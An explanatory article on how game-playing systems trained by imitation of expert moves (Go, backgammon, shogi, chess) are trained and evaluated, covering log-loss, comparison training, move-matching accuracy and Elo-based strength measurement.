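# Matching expert moves and playing well: how systems trained on expert choices are evaluated

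## How a system learns from expert choices

Imitation learning is a way of teaching a computer program a skill from records of what skilled people did. Each record pairs a situation with the choice a person made, and training adjusts the program until its output in each situation resembles that choice. Researchers have applied the method to board games, robots, driving and computer use. It is attractive because nobody has to write down what makes a choice good.

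One example comes from the board game Go. In *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) collected 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, and paired each with the move the player made next. They trained a 12-layer neural network on 27.4 million of these pairs to predict the move, one of 361 points on the board, without giving it the result of any game. On the remaining 2 million pairs, kept for testing, the network's top choice matched the human's move 55% of the time.

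The team wanted a program that wins at Go, but training pushes the network towards the expert's choice, which is not the same thing. A program can match good players on most moves and still lose because of a few decisive ones. It could also depart from the human's move often and find a better one each time. The question is how far better matching leads to more wins.

Three terms help distinguish matching expert moves from playing well. The expert, or demonstrator, is the skilled person who supplied the recorded choices. A policy is the trained system's rule for turning a situation into probabilities over the possible actions. For the Go network, that means 361 probabilities that add up to one. A reference score is a measure of quality from outside the demonstrations, such as a game result, a chess engine's evaluation or the reward in a simulated task.

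*Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) defines this kind of learning formally. The environment has a reward function, but the learner has no access to it. The learner gets sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator and tries to recover the demonstrator's policy. An evaluator may well have access to the reward in testing. The Go team, for example, played its finished network against other programs and counted the wins. In many practical tasks, however, no score is available in either training or testing, and agreement with the expert may be the only measure available.

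Builders of such systems usually expect a system that matches expert moves more often to also win more often. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) states the hypothesis that a program plays better the more its play agrees with the desired moves.

### Three ways to record a choice

How much a system can learn from an expert's choices depends on what the record of those choices contains. In the most detailed kind of record, the expert grades several moves in each position. Tesauro and Sejnowski used this kind in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon* (1987). Their database held 3,202 positions, each with a dice roll and the legal moves for that roll. One of the two researchers, a strong backgammon player, scored moves from −100 (worst possible) to +100 (best possible).

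These grades are the demonstrator's opinions, so they are not a reference score, but they do indicate how much worse one move is than another. Most moves in the database went unscored because no expert could comment on all of them. Leaving those moves out of training would have removed much of the variety from the examples. The pair skipped them most of the time (75% for ordinary rolls, 92% for doubles) and otherwise gave them a random target between −65 and +35, reasoning that a move the expert had passed over was more likely bad than good. The random targets, though crude, seem to have helped. A network trained without them won 45% of its games against Gammontool, a program from Sun Microsystems, while the best network won 59%, although the two also differed slightly in size.

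A year later, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, Tesauro stopped using grades. He argued that experts in many fields do not think in absolute scores and would find it very hard to produce them on a large scale, so it is more natural to record the options an expert had and the one they chose. Each record yields a set of pairs: if a roll allows twenty moves, the chosen move is paired with each of the other nineteen and counts as better. The network learns to output 1 or 0 depending on which of the two resulting positions is better.

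A network that only compares positions can rank them inconsistently, putting a above b, b above c, and c above a. Tesauro ruled this out by building the network from two mirror-image halves, each of which reduces one position to a single number, since numbers always have a consistent order. Either half also works alone as an evaluation function, a rule that assigns any position a number for how good it is.

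The training data came from 400 games in which Tesauro played both sides. On the largest and hardest category of test positions, agreement with his choices rose from 58% with the older scoring method to 65% with the comparison method. Wins against Gammontool rose from 59% to 64%. The comparison method produced the better player even though its labels were less detailed and it used about 300 weights instead of 8,000. This may be partly because it presented all the moves in each position, while the scoring method presented only three or four.

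The simplest records contain only the position and the move played. The Go network learned from records like these. They are easy to collect, since game servers produce millions of them as people play, but they don't show how close the alternatives were. The entry looks the same whether the player struggled to choose between two equally good moves or had only one sensible move.

### The log-loss objective

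To learn from bare choices, a network gives every legal move a in situation s a raw score z(a), which can be any number. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(b)), with the sum running over all legal moves b.

Training then minimises the log-loss, also called cross-entropy. This is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's actual choice. For N recorded decisions,

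L = −(1/N) Σ log π(aₙ | sₙ).

Take a single position with three legal moves, to which the network currently gives raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Move | Raw score z | exp(z) | Probability | Loss if the expert played it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.41 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 1.41 |
| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 2.41 |

Suppose the expert played B, so that the loss is 1.41. The slope of the loss with respect to a raw score is simply that move's probability, minus one if it is the move the expert played. That gives 0.665 for A, −0.755 for B and 0.090 for C. Moving each score one full step against its slope changes the scores to 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090. The probabilities become 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09, and the loss falls to 0.60. (Real training takes much smaller steps. It also changes the network's shared weights and not the scores directly, so a correction in one position shifts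 the probabilities in similar ones.)

B may have been brilliant, or it may have thrown the game away. The arithmetic is the same in both cases.

### Why the optimum is the average expert

Now let the same position come up many times, with different experts at the board. Say 60% of them play A, 30% play B and 10% play C. The average loss is

−(0.6 log π(A) + 0.3 log π(B) + 0.1 log π(C)),

and it reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the policy's probabilities are exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This follows from a standard identity. The average log-loss equals the entropy of the experts' choices, which no policy can change, plus a measure of mismatch between the experts' distribution and the policy's (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). The mismatch is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

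Suppose A and B are sound moves and C is a blunder that loses at once. The optimal imitator still plays C one time in ten. A policy that plays A, B and C with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 would play better because it would almost never blunder, but its log-loss would be worse, at 1.05.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove the general result. They imagine k experts, where expert i chooses according to a distribution fᵢ, and each recorded choice comes from one of the k picked at random. The policy with the lowest log-loss is then the plain average,

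f̄(a | s) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(a | s).

If the policy draws its moves from f̄, its expected reward is the average of the experts' expected rewards, so it cannot exceed that of the best expert. A policy that chooses its most probable moves more often than the learned probabilities specify can outperform the best expert.

The proof assumes unlimited data, a learner that can represent any function, and experts who face the same spread of positions and carry equal weight. None of these assumptions holds for real game records. Zhang and colleagues point out that chess games branch so widely beyond about move 15 that the experts cannot have covered every position. Most positions therefore lack a large set of recorded choices to average, and the network has to generalise from similar positions. Strong players also steer games into different positions from weak ones. It seems safest to read the average expert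 as the target of training, not as a description of any finished network.

### Comparison training and Bonanza

Many strong game programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations and applying an evaluation function to the positions where the search stops. For decades programmers tuned those functions by hand. Comparison training fits them to expert moves instead. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) traces the method from Tesauro's program Neurogammon, which won a gold medal at the first Computer Olympiad in 1989, to IBM's chess machine Deep Blue, where it set some of the weights, and then to the shogi program Bonanza.

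The evaluation function is typically a weighted sum of features,

e(p) = Σ wᵢ fᵢ(p),

where a feature fᵢ might be the number of rooks a player owns, or whether the king stands on one particular square with a certain piece on another. For each recorded position, the program evaluates the position after the expert's move and the position after every alternative. An error is an alternative that comes out at least as high as the expert's move. The natural aim is to find weights that make the total number of errors small.

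A count of errors is hard to minimise because it changes in jumps, with no slope to follow. Hoki and Kaneko replace each yes-or-no error with a smooth curve, T(x) = 1/(1 + exp(ax)), where a is a positive constant and x is the value of the expert's move minus the value of the alternative. The curve is close to 0 when the expert's move is well ahead, ½ when the two tie, and close to 1 when the expert's move is well behind. Tseng and colleagues use a simpler rule. They take the alternatives that currently outrank the expert's move, average the difference in features between the expert's position and theirs, and add that average to the weights. If the expert's positions consistently have safer kings than the alternatives, the weight on king safety rises.

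Evaluating the position immediately after a move can be misleading in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just captured a defended pawn, the player appears to have gained a pawn, but the opponent can take the queen on the next move. The remedy, which Hoki and Kaneko trace to the early chess machine Deep Thought, is to search ahead from each candidate move and compare the positions at the end of each principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. Kaneko and Yamaguchi define a move's value this way in *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi*, and report building a strong program's evaluation function with more than 20,000 features.

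The line of best play depends on the weights, and the weights depend on where the lines end. Hoki and Kaneko therefore search every training position with the current weights, make 32 small updates with the lines held fixed, and then search again. Each update changes a weight by at most one integer step, so most of the lines stay valid until the next search. Two hundred rounds took about a week on a workstation.

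Deeper searches during training help up to a point. Tseng and colleagues trained versions of their Chinese chess program with searches of one to four plies, where a ply is one move by one side. Extra depth usually made the program stronger, but with their largest set of features, the gain was small by four plies. The four-ply version scored 51.5% against the three-ply version, and a five-ply version scored 49.4% against the four-ply one.

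Bonanza, written by Hoki, is the best-known success. It plays shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Hoki and Kaneko fitted the more than 40 million weights of its evaluation function to 4.47 million expert moves, mostly from professional games. These moves gave 368 million pairs of chosen and rejected moves. With a shallow search, the function picked the expert's move in 37% of test positions. Bonanza won the World Computer Shogi Championship in 2006 with an earlier form of the method and again in 2013 with the full one. By 2013, no program with a handmade evaluation function had reached the top five for five years.

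Search contributed to those titles as well as imitation. Bonanza examined about three million positions a second on a twelve-thread machine. In tests at fixed depths, it won roughly 80% of games against an otherwise identical copy that searched one level less deeply. It used the expert games to learn how to evaluate the position at the end of each line it searched.

Comparison training also handles disagreement among experts differently from log-loss training. If one expert chose a and another chose b in the same position, the training data imply two conflicting constraints: a should rank above b, and b above a. Hoki and Kaneko note that such constraints cancel out. The evaluation function therefore learns no preference between the two moves from that position, whereas a policy trained with log-loss would give each its share of probability.

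### Conditioning on the expert's rank

Experts carry very unequal weight in data from a public game server. KGS holds more games by players of low dan rank than by players of high dan rank (dan grades run upwards from 1, and the Go network's data covered nine of them). Log-loss counts every recorded move equally, so the players who played the most have the most influence on the average. Suppose 1-dan players make 80% of the decisions in some kind of position and find the right move 40% of the time, while 9-dan players make the other 20% and find it 90% of the time. The pooled target for the right move is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.5, so even the best possible imitator of the mixture finds it only half the time, which is much closer to the weak players' rate than to the strong players'.

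Maddison and colleagues anticipated this problem. Training on all the games would have produced a network that mainly imitated weaker players, and training only on the strongest players' games would have thrown away most of the data. Instead, they made the player's rank part of the input. They added nine input planes, one per rank, and filled the plane for the player's rank with ones and the rest with zeros. In the example above, the optimum is then 0.4 for 1 dan and 0.9 for 9 dan, and the network can still learn what the ranks have in common from all the games. After training, the user sets the rank input to 9 dan and lets the network play.

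The network won more games when its rank input was set higher. Against a fixed opponent, a 10-layer network trained without rank information, it won 49.2% of games at 1 dan, 60.1% at 5 dan and 67.9% at 9 dan. The standard errors were 3.6, 1.6 and 5.0 points, so the difference between 1 dan and 9 dan is well supported, but the difference between 5 dan and 9 dan is less certain.

Rank does give the system a little information about results, because servers calculate it from wins and losses, but it labels the player, not the move. A 9-dan player's blunder goes into training as a 9-dan move, so the imitator still learns the average play at that rank, mistakes included. Fitting one policy to demonstrators who differ makes the fit worse, whether or not the data includes ranks. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) compares a single policy for all demonstrators with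 a model that has separate expertise parameters for each, and proves that the single policy reaches an equally low log-loss only if all the demonstrators behave identically.

The choice of demonstrators matters for comparison training too. Hoki and Kaneko retrained Bonanza's evaluation function on equal-sized sets of amateur games and played each version against one trained on grandmaster games. The version trained on games by players rated 1010 to 1279 won 33% of the time, and the version trained on games by players rated 2050 or more won 42%. That gap is narrower than the difference in ratings would suggest, probably in part because every version started from weights already fitted to the expert records.

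Chess researchers have since used conditioning for a different purpose, to predict how players of a given strength will move, including their mistakes. *Matilda* (2026), which uses human-move prediction to guide search, outlines how these models developed. Maia trained a separate network for each rating band, Maia-2 combined the skill levels in a single network, and Maia-3 is currently the most accurate predictor of human moves. KataGo's human-imitation network does the same for Go and takes both strength and era of play as inputs. *Chessformer* (2026), which presents Maia-3, also corrects the imbalance in the data by re-sampling games during training so that all skill levels appear equally often.

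Setting Maia-2 to a low rating does not appear to remove what the network has learned. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, studied positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low settings and finds the best move at high ones. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state. The classifiers' accuracy stayed near 96% at every setting. When they retrained only the network's final layer, the share of best moves in the lowest rating band rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network could already solve these hand-picked positions at another setting, so the size of the increase does not generalize to chess as a whole. Still, when a network trained to imitate players of a given rating plays badly, it may be imitating weak players very accurately.

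### Networks trained on engine evaluations

Some networks trained on positions from human games learn from a chess engine's evaluations rather than the players' moves. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes networks trained by supervised learning on positions from 10 million games on the online chess site Lichess. The engine Stockfish 16 supplied the labels by estimating the winning chances after every legal move in each position, 15.3 billion estimates in all. Records of human choices do not contain such scores for every option. The networks used no search during play, and the largest reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against human opponents.

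Behavioural cloning is the usual name for imitation learning by supervised prediction. Ruoss and colleagues use the term for a variant that copies Stockfish's best move and ignores the move the human played. Their results show how much playing strength is lost when the training data records only the chosen move. With 40 million training examples for each method, the network trained on Stockfish's moves finished about 250 Elo points below the networks trained on its evaluations. A gap of that size gives the stronger side an expected score of about 81%.

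Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the best-move label discards too much information, and that training on the engine's full distribution over moves would close most of the gap. They did not test this. An engine can produce such a distribution, but human game records usually can't provide one, because they hold one move per decision and most positions outside the opening occur only once.

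## Measuring agreement with the expert

Evaluators usually test an imitator by measuring how often its most probable move matches the expert's. Chess researchers call this move-matching accuracy. To get a meaningful figure, an evaluator sets some games aside before training, chooses which moves from those games to count, computes one or more measures, and estimates how much of the result could be due to chance.

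### Splitting the data by games

The test positions should come from games that were not used in training. If an evaluator shuffles all the positions together before setting some aside, a test position from move 20 of a game will usually have neighbours from the same game in the training set. Many networks take recent moves as input, so one trained on the position at move 21 has already received the expert's move 20. Maddison and colleagues avoided this by splitting their Go data before shuffling it, so that the 2 million test pairs came from different games from the training pairs.

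Splitting by date has the same effect. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) trained a predictor of human chess moves on Lichess games from 2024, monitored the training on games from January 2025, and ran the final test on games from February 2025. The January set is needed because a design chosen for its score on a set of positions will tend to have an inflated score on that set. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) describe a chess network that users steer with written prompts. They chose between designs partly by agreement on a set of 11,225 positions, and later reported the finished model's agreement on the same set. The bias is probably small, but a fresh set would have removed it.

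### Choosing which decisions count

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020), which introduced the Maia networks, set the usual rules for choosing test positions in chess. For each of nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, the team drew 10,000 Lichess games in which both players belonged to the band, leaving out the fastest formats. They discarded the first 10 plies of every game and any move made with less than 30 seconds left on the clock, which left about 500,000 positions in each band. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, also excluded opening plies and low-time moves in this way when they tested their predictor, Allie. Their test set contains 884,049 positions from 18,000 blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes. Later studies have reused this test set.

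Researchers leave out the opening moves because there are only so many ways to begin a game, and a network can memorise them. On Lichess games this raises the score, although removing easy matches might be expected to lower it. Siu and Istead ran the same models on Allie's test games with and without the first 10 plies. Leaving them out raised Allie's agreement from 55.7% to 56.4% and UniMaia's from 54.5% to 55.5%. Maia-2 gained more, from 49.6% to 52.3%, because its training had skipped those moves. A likely explanation for the rise is that several opening moves are about equally popular, so a network can predict their frequencies perfectly and still be unable to predict which one a particular player will choose. On over-the-board tournament games, Allie's score fell from 55.7% to 54.5% without the opening moves, perhaps because tournament players follow established openings more closely.

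Moves made under time pressure are excluded because players about to run out of time often play almost anything. No predictor can anticipate a random move, so this exclusion should raise agreement, though it is less clear by how much. Both exclusions also narrow what the score covers, so a high score on the remaining positions is not evidence that a network can predict how people play in the opening or in a time scramble.

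### Four measures

The simplest measure is move-matching accuracy, also called top-1 agreement, which counts a success when the policy's most probable move is the expert's. Top-n agreement counts a success when the expert's move is among the policy's n most probable. The Go network of Maddison and colleagues reached 94% with n = 10, which is useful to a search program that needs a short list of candidate moves.

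The other two measures use the probability that the policy gave to the expert's move. Expected accuracy is the plain average of that probability:

E = (1/N) Σ π(aₙ | sₙ).

The average probability that a policy assigns to the expert's move equals the agreement expected if the policy drew its moves at random from its own probabilities. Log-loss, the training objective from the previous section, can also be used as a test measure on held-out decisions, where lower values are better.

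The table below compares two invented policies on five positions. Both rank the expert's move first in positions 1 to 3 and another move first in positions 4 and 5.

| Position | First choice matches? | Cautious policy: probability of expert's move | Loss | Confident policy: probability of expert's move | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
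| 3 | Yes | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | No | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 5 | No | 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| Average | 60% | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 1.60 |

Both policies have 60% top-1 agreement. The cautious policy has a much better log-loss because the confident one gave almost no probability to the expert's moves in positions 4 and 5. However, the confident policy has higher expected accuracy.

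The earlier example, in which 60% of experts play A, 30% play B and 10% play C, shows why this reversal happens. A policy with exactly those probabilities has an expected accuracy of 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. A policy that assigns all its probability to A scores 0.60, although its log-loss is infinite as soon as one expert plays B. Expected accuracy is therefore higher for the overconfident policy, whereas log-loss is best when the policy's probabilities equal the experts'.

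In *UniMaia*, a second version of the model, trained further to predict things like the time a player will take, had lower top-1 agreement on Allie's test set than the first (54.7% against 55.5%) but higher expected accuracy (43.8% against 42.2%). Siu and Istead suggest that the extra training improved the model's calibration, meaning how well its probabilities match real frequencies. That may be true, but expected accuracy could also have risen simply because the model became more confident. Log-loss on the same positions would help settle whether calibration improved.

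A log-loss is easier to interpret when converted to perplexity, which is its exponential. The smallest of the three main Maia-3 networks in *Chessformer* had a log-loss of 1.387 on Allie's test set, and e^1.387 is about 4. On average, the network's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely moves. Its top-1 agreement was 55.4%.

### How certain the figure is

If the test decisions were independent, the standard error of an agreement rate p over N decisions would be √(p(1 − p)/N). For Allie's 55.7% on 884,049 positions, this formula gives 0.05 percentage points, or a 95% interval of about ±0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues report the same margin.

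The 884,049 positions come from about 18 thousand games, roughly 49 from each, so the decisions are not fully independent. One erratic player can produce a run of misses. The true margin of error is therefore probably somewhat wider than one calculated by assuming independence. An evaluator can estimate it by repeatedly resampling whole games and recomputing the agreement.

Small subgroups have much larger margins of error. Allie's test set has only 205 positions at ratings above 2850, which gives a margin of about seven percentage points. To compare models across skill levels, the *Chessformer* team added games from August and September 2025 to the rating bands that had few positions, for a total of 1,087,778 positions.

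Measured agreement depends on chance in training as well as on which positions are chosen for the test. When Siu and Istead repeated a small trial run four times with identical settings, agreement on the same 11,225 positions ranged from 52.5% to 53.2%. A margin of error calculated from the number of test positions does not include this variation.

### The ceiling on agreement

Perfect agreement is out of reach because experts differ from one another. They also differ from themselves, since the same player may choose another move when the same position comes up again. If six of ten experts choose one move in a position, a predictor that always names that move is right 60% of the time, and no other predictor can do better. Over a whole test set, the highest possible top-1 agreement is the average probability of the most popular move:

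ceiling = average over positions of max p(a | s).

If the most popular moves in three positions have shares of 60%, 90% and 40%, the ceiling for the three is 63%.

The ceiling on accuracy depends on the information the predictor receives, and extra information can raise it but never lower it. Suppose the six experts who chose the popular move are all rated above 2000, and the other four, who all chose a second move, are rated below 2000. A predictor that receives the ratings can then be right every time.

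Experts also match each other less often than the best possible predictor matches them. In the position where 60%, 30% and 10% of experts choose the three moves, two experts picked at random play the same move 46% of the time, while a predictor that always names the most popular move matches an expert 60% of the time. A network can therefore match experts more often than they match each other without being better at the game than they are.

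A 6-dan player on the team behind the Go network predicted the moves in positions sampled at random from the test set and got 52% right, with a margin of ±5.8 points. The network's 55% is well inside that range, so the two were about level. The margin is wide because the sample was small, about 75 positions if the margin is one standard error and fewer than 300 if it is a 95% interval.

Nobody can directly calculate the ceiling on agreement for a chess test set, because so few positions occur more than once. *Chessformer* offers indirect evidence. Agreement with weak and intermediate players seems to level off at around 50%, and a larger network improves agreement several times more for strong players than for weak ones. The paper's explanation is that weak play is simple but erratic, so a better model has little left to learn, whereas strong play is consistent but takes a more capable model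 to predict.

This is plausible, but a plateau in one family of models could also come from missing information. When Kumar S added the recent moves and the clock to Otter's input, its agreement with players rated below 1100 rose from 42.3% to 49.5%, so some of what had looked like randomness was predictable. Even so, Otter still failed to match about half of these players' moves.

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, object that move matching counts natural human variation as error. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players, including Capablanca and Kasparov, and compared the overall distribution of each player's moves with the model's. They reduced each move to a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15 × 15 grid, and measured the distance between the two distributions across the grid, where 0 means they are identical.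 Adding a short search to the adapted model lowered its average agreement with the players' moves from 45.5% to 26.3%, but also reduced the distance between the distributions from 0.141 to 0.101.

The distance carries information about style, since two samples of one player's games were always closer than samples from two different players. But a model could fill the grid in the right proportions while choosing the wrong move in nearly every position. The team also acknowledges that search may simply have smoothed the distribution. This overall comparison seems better as a supplement to move matching than as a replacement.

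### Human-move prediction in chess

Before Maia, the common way to make a chess engine play at a human level was to limit how far it searched. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such versions of Stockfish and found that limiting search did not make the engine match human moves more often. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak players they would have beaten easily. Maia, trained on human games and used without search, predicted human moves much better. Each of its nine networks was most accurate for players near the rating it was trained on.

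There are published results on Allie's 884,049 positions for the main systems since then. Maia* refers to the original nine networks, using whichever is closest to the player's rating each time. Each figure has a reported margin of ±0.1 points.

| System | Parameters | Top-1 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Maia* (2020) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
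| Allie (2024) | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, small (2026) | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium (2026) | 23 million | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large (2026) | 79 million | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5 predicted human moves better than the first two Maia systems, although it is a general language model that, as far as Zhang and colleagues know, nobody trained specifically to play chess. The small Maia-3 came within 0.3 points of Allie with about a seventieth of the parameters, so size alone explains little of the progress. *Chessformer* credits much of the progress to a design that treats each square as a separate input and learns how the squares relate in a given position.

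Maia-3 has the highest score on this test set among these systems and the newer ones, with 57.1%, published in May 2026. UniMaia reached 55.5%. Otter, from August 2026, was tested on other positions.

Small gaps in the table deserve some caution. When Siu and Istead reran several of the older models on the same benchmark with their own software, Allie scored 56.4% instead of 55.7%, Maia-2 52.3% instead of 52.0%, and Maia* 50.8% instead of 51.6%. These shifts are up to eight times the reported margin, and they presumably come from differences in how the two teams prepared the data and ran the models. Maia-3 led Allie by 1.4 points in the published figures, but Siu and Istead did not run Maia-3, so it is hard to know how much of that lead would remain under identical conditions.

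### What earlier moves add

A chess position, together with a few details such as castling rights, contains everything needed to find the best move. Earlier moves still help predict what a particular person will play, because people follow plans and their past moves reveal their habits and weaknesses.

*Chessformer* reports that the small Maia-3 network matched players' moves 54.0% of the time when it received only the current position and 55.4% when it also received the previous seven. Extending the history to 31 positions did not improve the result further. The gain was largest for low-rated players, which fits the idea that history helps by providing information about the player.

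Kumar S found a much larger effect. Otter's agreement rose from 47.6% to 52.9% when it was given the last 20 moves, and to 55.2% when it was also given the time control and the clock. Kumar S concludes that the lack of history is the main limitation of models that use only the position. That conclusion seems too strong. Otter without history was a weak model, well below the 53.3% that Maia-2 achieved without history on its own test set. Otter's test also includes the opening, where the extra inputs helped most, raising agreement from 39.5% to 52.1% in the first 10 plies.

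Game history probably explains part of the jump from Maia-2 to Allie, but the original Maia is harder to compare because sources disagree about whether it used history. *Chessformer* lists it as using none, while McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg write that they included the game's history.

An input that improves prediction does not necessarily improve play. Maddison and colleagues gave their Go network information about how recently each stone had been placed, which strongly predicts the next move. Clark and Storkey, who built a similar network at about the same time, left this information out because they believed it would make the network play worse, but neither team tested this.

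### Comparing figures from different test sets

Otter's 55.2% is not directly comparable with Allie's 55.7% in the table because the two were measured on different tasks. Otter's 1.1 million test positions come from rapid games, which are slower than blitz, and include the opening. They also give equal weight to 11 rating brackets, which alone can change the total, since Otter's agreement ranged from 49.5% for players rated below 1100 to 57.4% for those rated between 1900 and 1999. A test set with more strong players would have produced a higher figure for the same network.

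The results for Allie in Siu and Istead show how large such effects can be. With the first 10 plies excluded, Allie matched 57.2% of moves in the original Maia test games but 48.1% in games from January 2013 by players rated 900 to 1100. This nine-point difference is larger than the whole improvement from Maia* to Maia-3. Maia-2 matched 52.0% of moves on Allie's blitz positions but 45.0% in the games of the 16 famous players, who were far stronger than most of the players whose games it was trained on.

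Kumar S reports that Otter beats Maia-2 by two points. The Maia-2 score used in that comparison, 53.25%, is the published result on Maia-2's own test set. Otter may well be the better predictor, but showing that would require running both models on the same positions.

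## Measuring playing strength

Evaluators can measure agreement using positions from other people's games, but to measure strength they have to let the system play whole games. An evaluator decides exactly which system is playing, chooses opponents, varies the openings and colours, and sets a rule for illegal moves, then runs the games and converts the results to a rating. Any of these choices can change the rating.

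### Setting up the games

A policy only gives probabilities for moves, so it needs a rule for picking one before it can play. A greedy system always plays its most probable move. A system can also draw a move at random from its probabilities, perhaps at a lower sampling temperature. The same network can be stronger under one rule than under another, so a rating applies to the combination of network and rule. In the Allie study, Zhang and colleagues tested one network as four players. One drew moves from the probabilities, one played greedily with its rating input set to 2500, and two added search.

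A rating also reflects any helper software used during play. When several moves all looked certain to win, the searchless network of Ruoss and colleagues sometimes switched between them without ever finishing the game. The team therefore added a check. If the network's top five moves all had estimated winning chances above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The rating therefore reflects a little help from Stockfish, but only in positions that were almost won.

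The usual opponent is a weakened version of Stockfish. The engine's skill levels run from 0 to 20. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), a study of chess networks trained on individual grandmasters' games, a low level makes Stockfish choose inferior moves more often rather than shortening its search. Playing strength rises unevenly, from about 1320 Elo at level 0 to 1468 at level 1, about 2204 at level 5 and 3200 or more at level 20. These figures shift with the hardware, the version and the time allowed. Stockfish also accepts a target rating. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) set it to 2000 to test a chess network that follows written descriptions of a playing style.

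Two programs that always play their top move will repeat the same game. Badanin therefore started games between networks from a set of standard openings and played each opening twice, with the colours swapped. The swap cancels White's small advantage. In the 1.07 billion Lichess games that Badanin collected for training, White won 49.1% and Black 44.7%. Counting draws as half, White scored 52.2%, which is worth about 15 Elo points. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025), all but one of the networks played 500 games with each colour against every Stockfish level from 0 to 10. The exception could play only White because of limits in its training data, so its rating is probably slightly too high.

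Networks that write their moves as text sometimes write illegal ones. An evaluator can count an illegal move as a loss, allow several attempts, or let the network choose only among legal moves. This choice greatly affects the scores of weaker networks. Five of the networks in *Mixture of Masters* scored 64.1% on average against Stockfish level 0 when nothing prevented illegal moves and 77.1% when software ruled them out, a difference of about 110 Elo. Without the restriction, the test measures how well a network knows the rules as well as how well it chooses among legal moves.

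### From results to a rating

A player's score is its wins plus half its draws, divided by the number of games. The Elo system links this score to the difference in rating, D, between the player and the opponent:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where E is the expected score. For a player rated 200 points above the opponent, 10^(−0.5) is 0.316, so E = 1/1.316 = 0.76. The stronger player should score about 76%. The rating regulations of the International Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), contain a conversion table that also gives 0.76 for gaps of 198 to 206 points.

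Solving the formula for D turns a score S into a rating difference:

D = 400 log₁₀(S / (1 − S)).

Badanin's base network won 139 games, drew 283 and lost 577 against Stockfish set to a rating of 2000. Its score was (139 + 141.5)/999 = 28.1%, which gives a rating difference of D = −163 and a rating of 1837.

With several opponents, an evaluator can fit one rating per player to all the results at once. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model finds the ratings that make the observed results most likely. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* instead uses Elo's update rule, which raises or lowers a rating according to how far the results differ from expectation. That rule was designed for people, whose strength changes over time. Fitting all the games together makes more sense for a finished network, because it does not change.

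### How many games a rating takes

Suppose a system scores 50% over 300 games with no draws. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/300), or 2.9 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, about ±5.7 points, which is roughly ±39 Elo. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of games.

| Games | Margin on the score | Margin in Elo |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±69 |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±39 |
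| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±22 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | ±7 |
| 960,400 | ±0.1 point | ±0.7 |

Draws narrow these margins somewhat because a drawn game varies less from the average than a win or a loss.

Allie's agreement rate, by comparison, has a reported margin of ±0.1 points. Measuring a match score that precisely would take nearly a million games, because each game produces only one result but provides dozens of positions for an agreement test. Games also take longer to run, since the opponent has to compute its moves too. Badanin found that Stockfish, at 0.05 seconds a move, took about four times as long per move as the network under test.

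Measuring strength precisely takes many games, so researchers often use agreement with expert moves as a stand-in, especially when they compare many versions of a system. A version that is 20 Elo stronger than another should score 52.9% against it. Without draws, the two would have to play about 1,200 games to bring the margin of error down to the size of that advantage. When Badanin tested the same network in two batches of 1,000 games, its rating was 1817 in one and 1776 in the other. Badanin had also picked this network as the best of about 70 noisy runs, and acknowledges that part of its lead was probably luck.

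### The ChessFormer test

In *Transcendence*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether their ChessFormer networks (unrelated to the later *Chessformer*) could outplay the players whose games they were trained on. They trained each network on games by players below a certain Lichess rating, and needed to rate the networks on the same scale to make the comparison.

The opponents, Stockfish 16.1 at levels 1, 3 and 5, were rated first. With a tenth of a second per move, they played several hundred games on Lichess against three of the original Maia bots, which imitate players rated about 1100, 1500 and 1900. The results put the three Stockfish levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45, 45 and 59 points.

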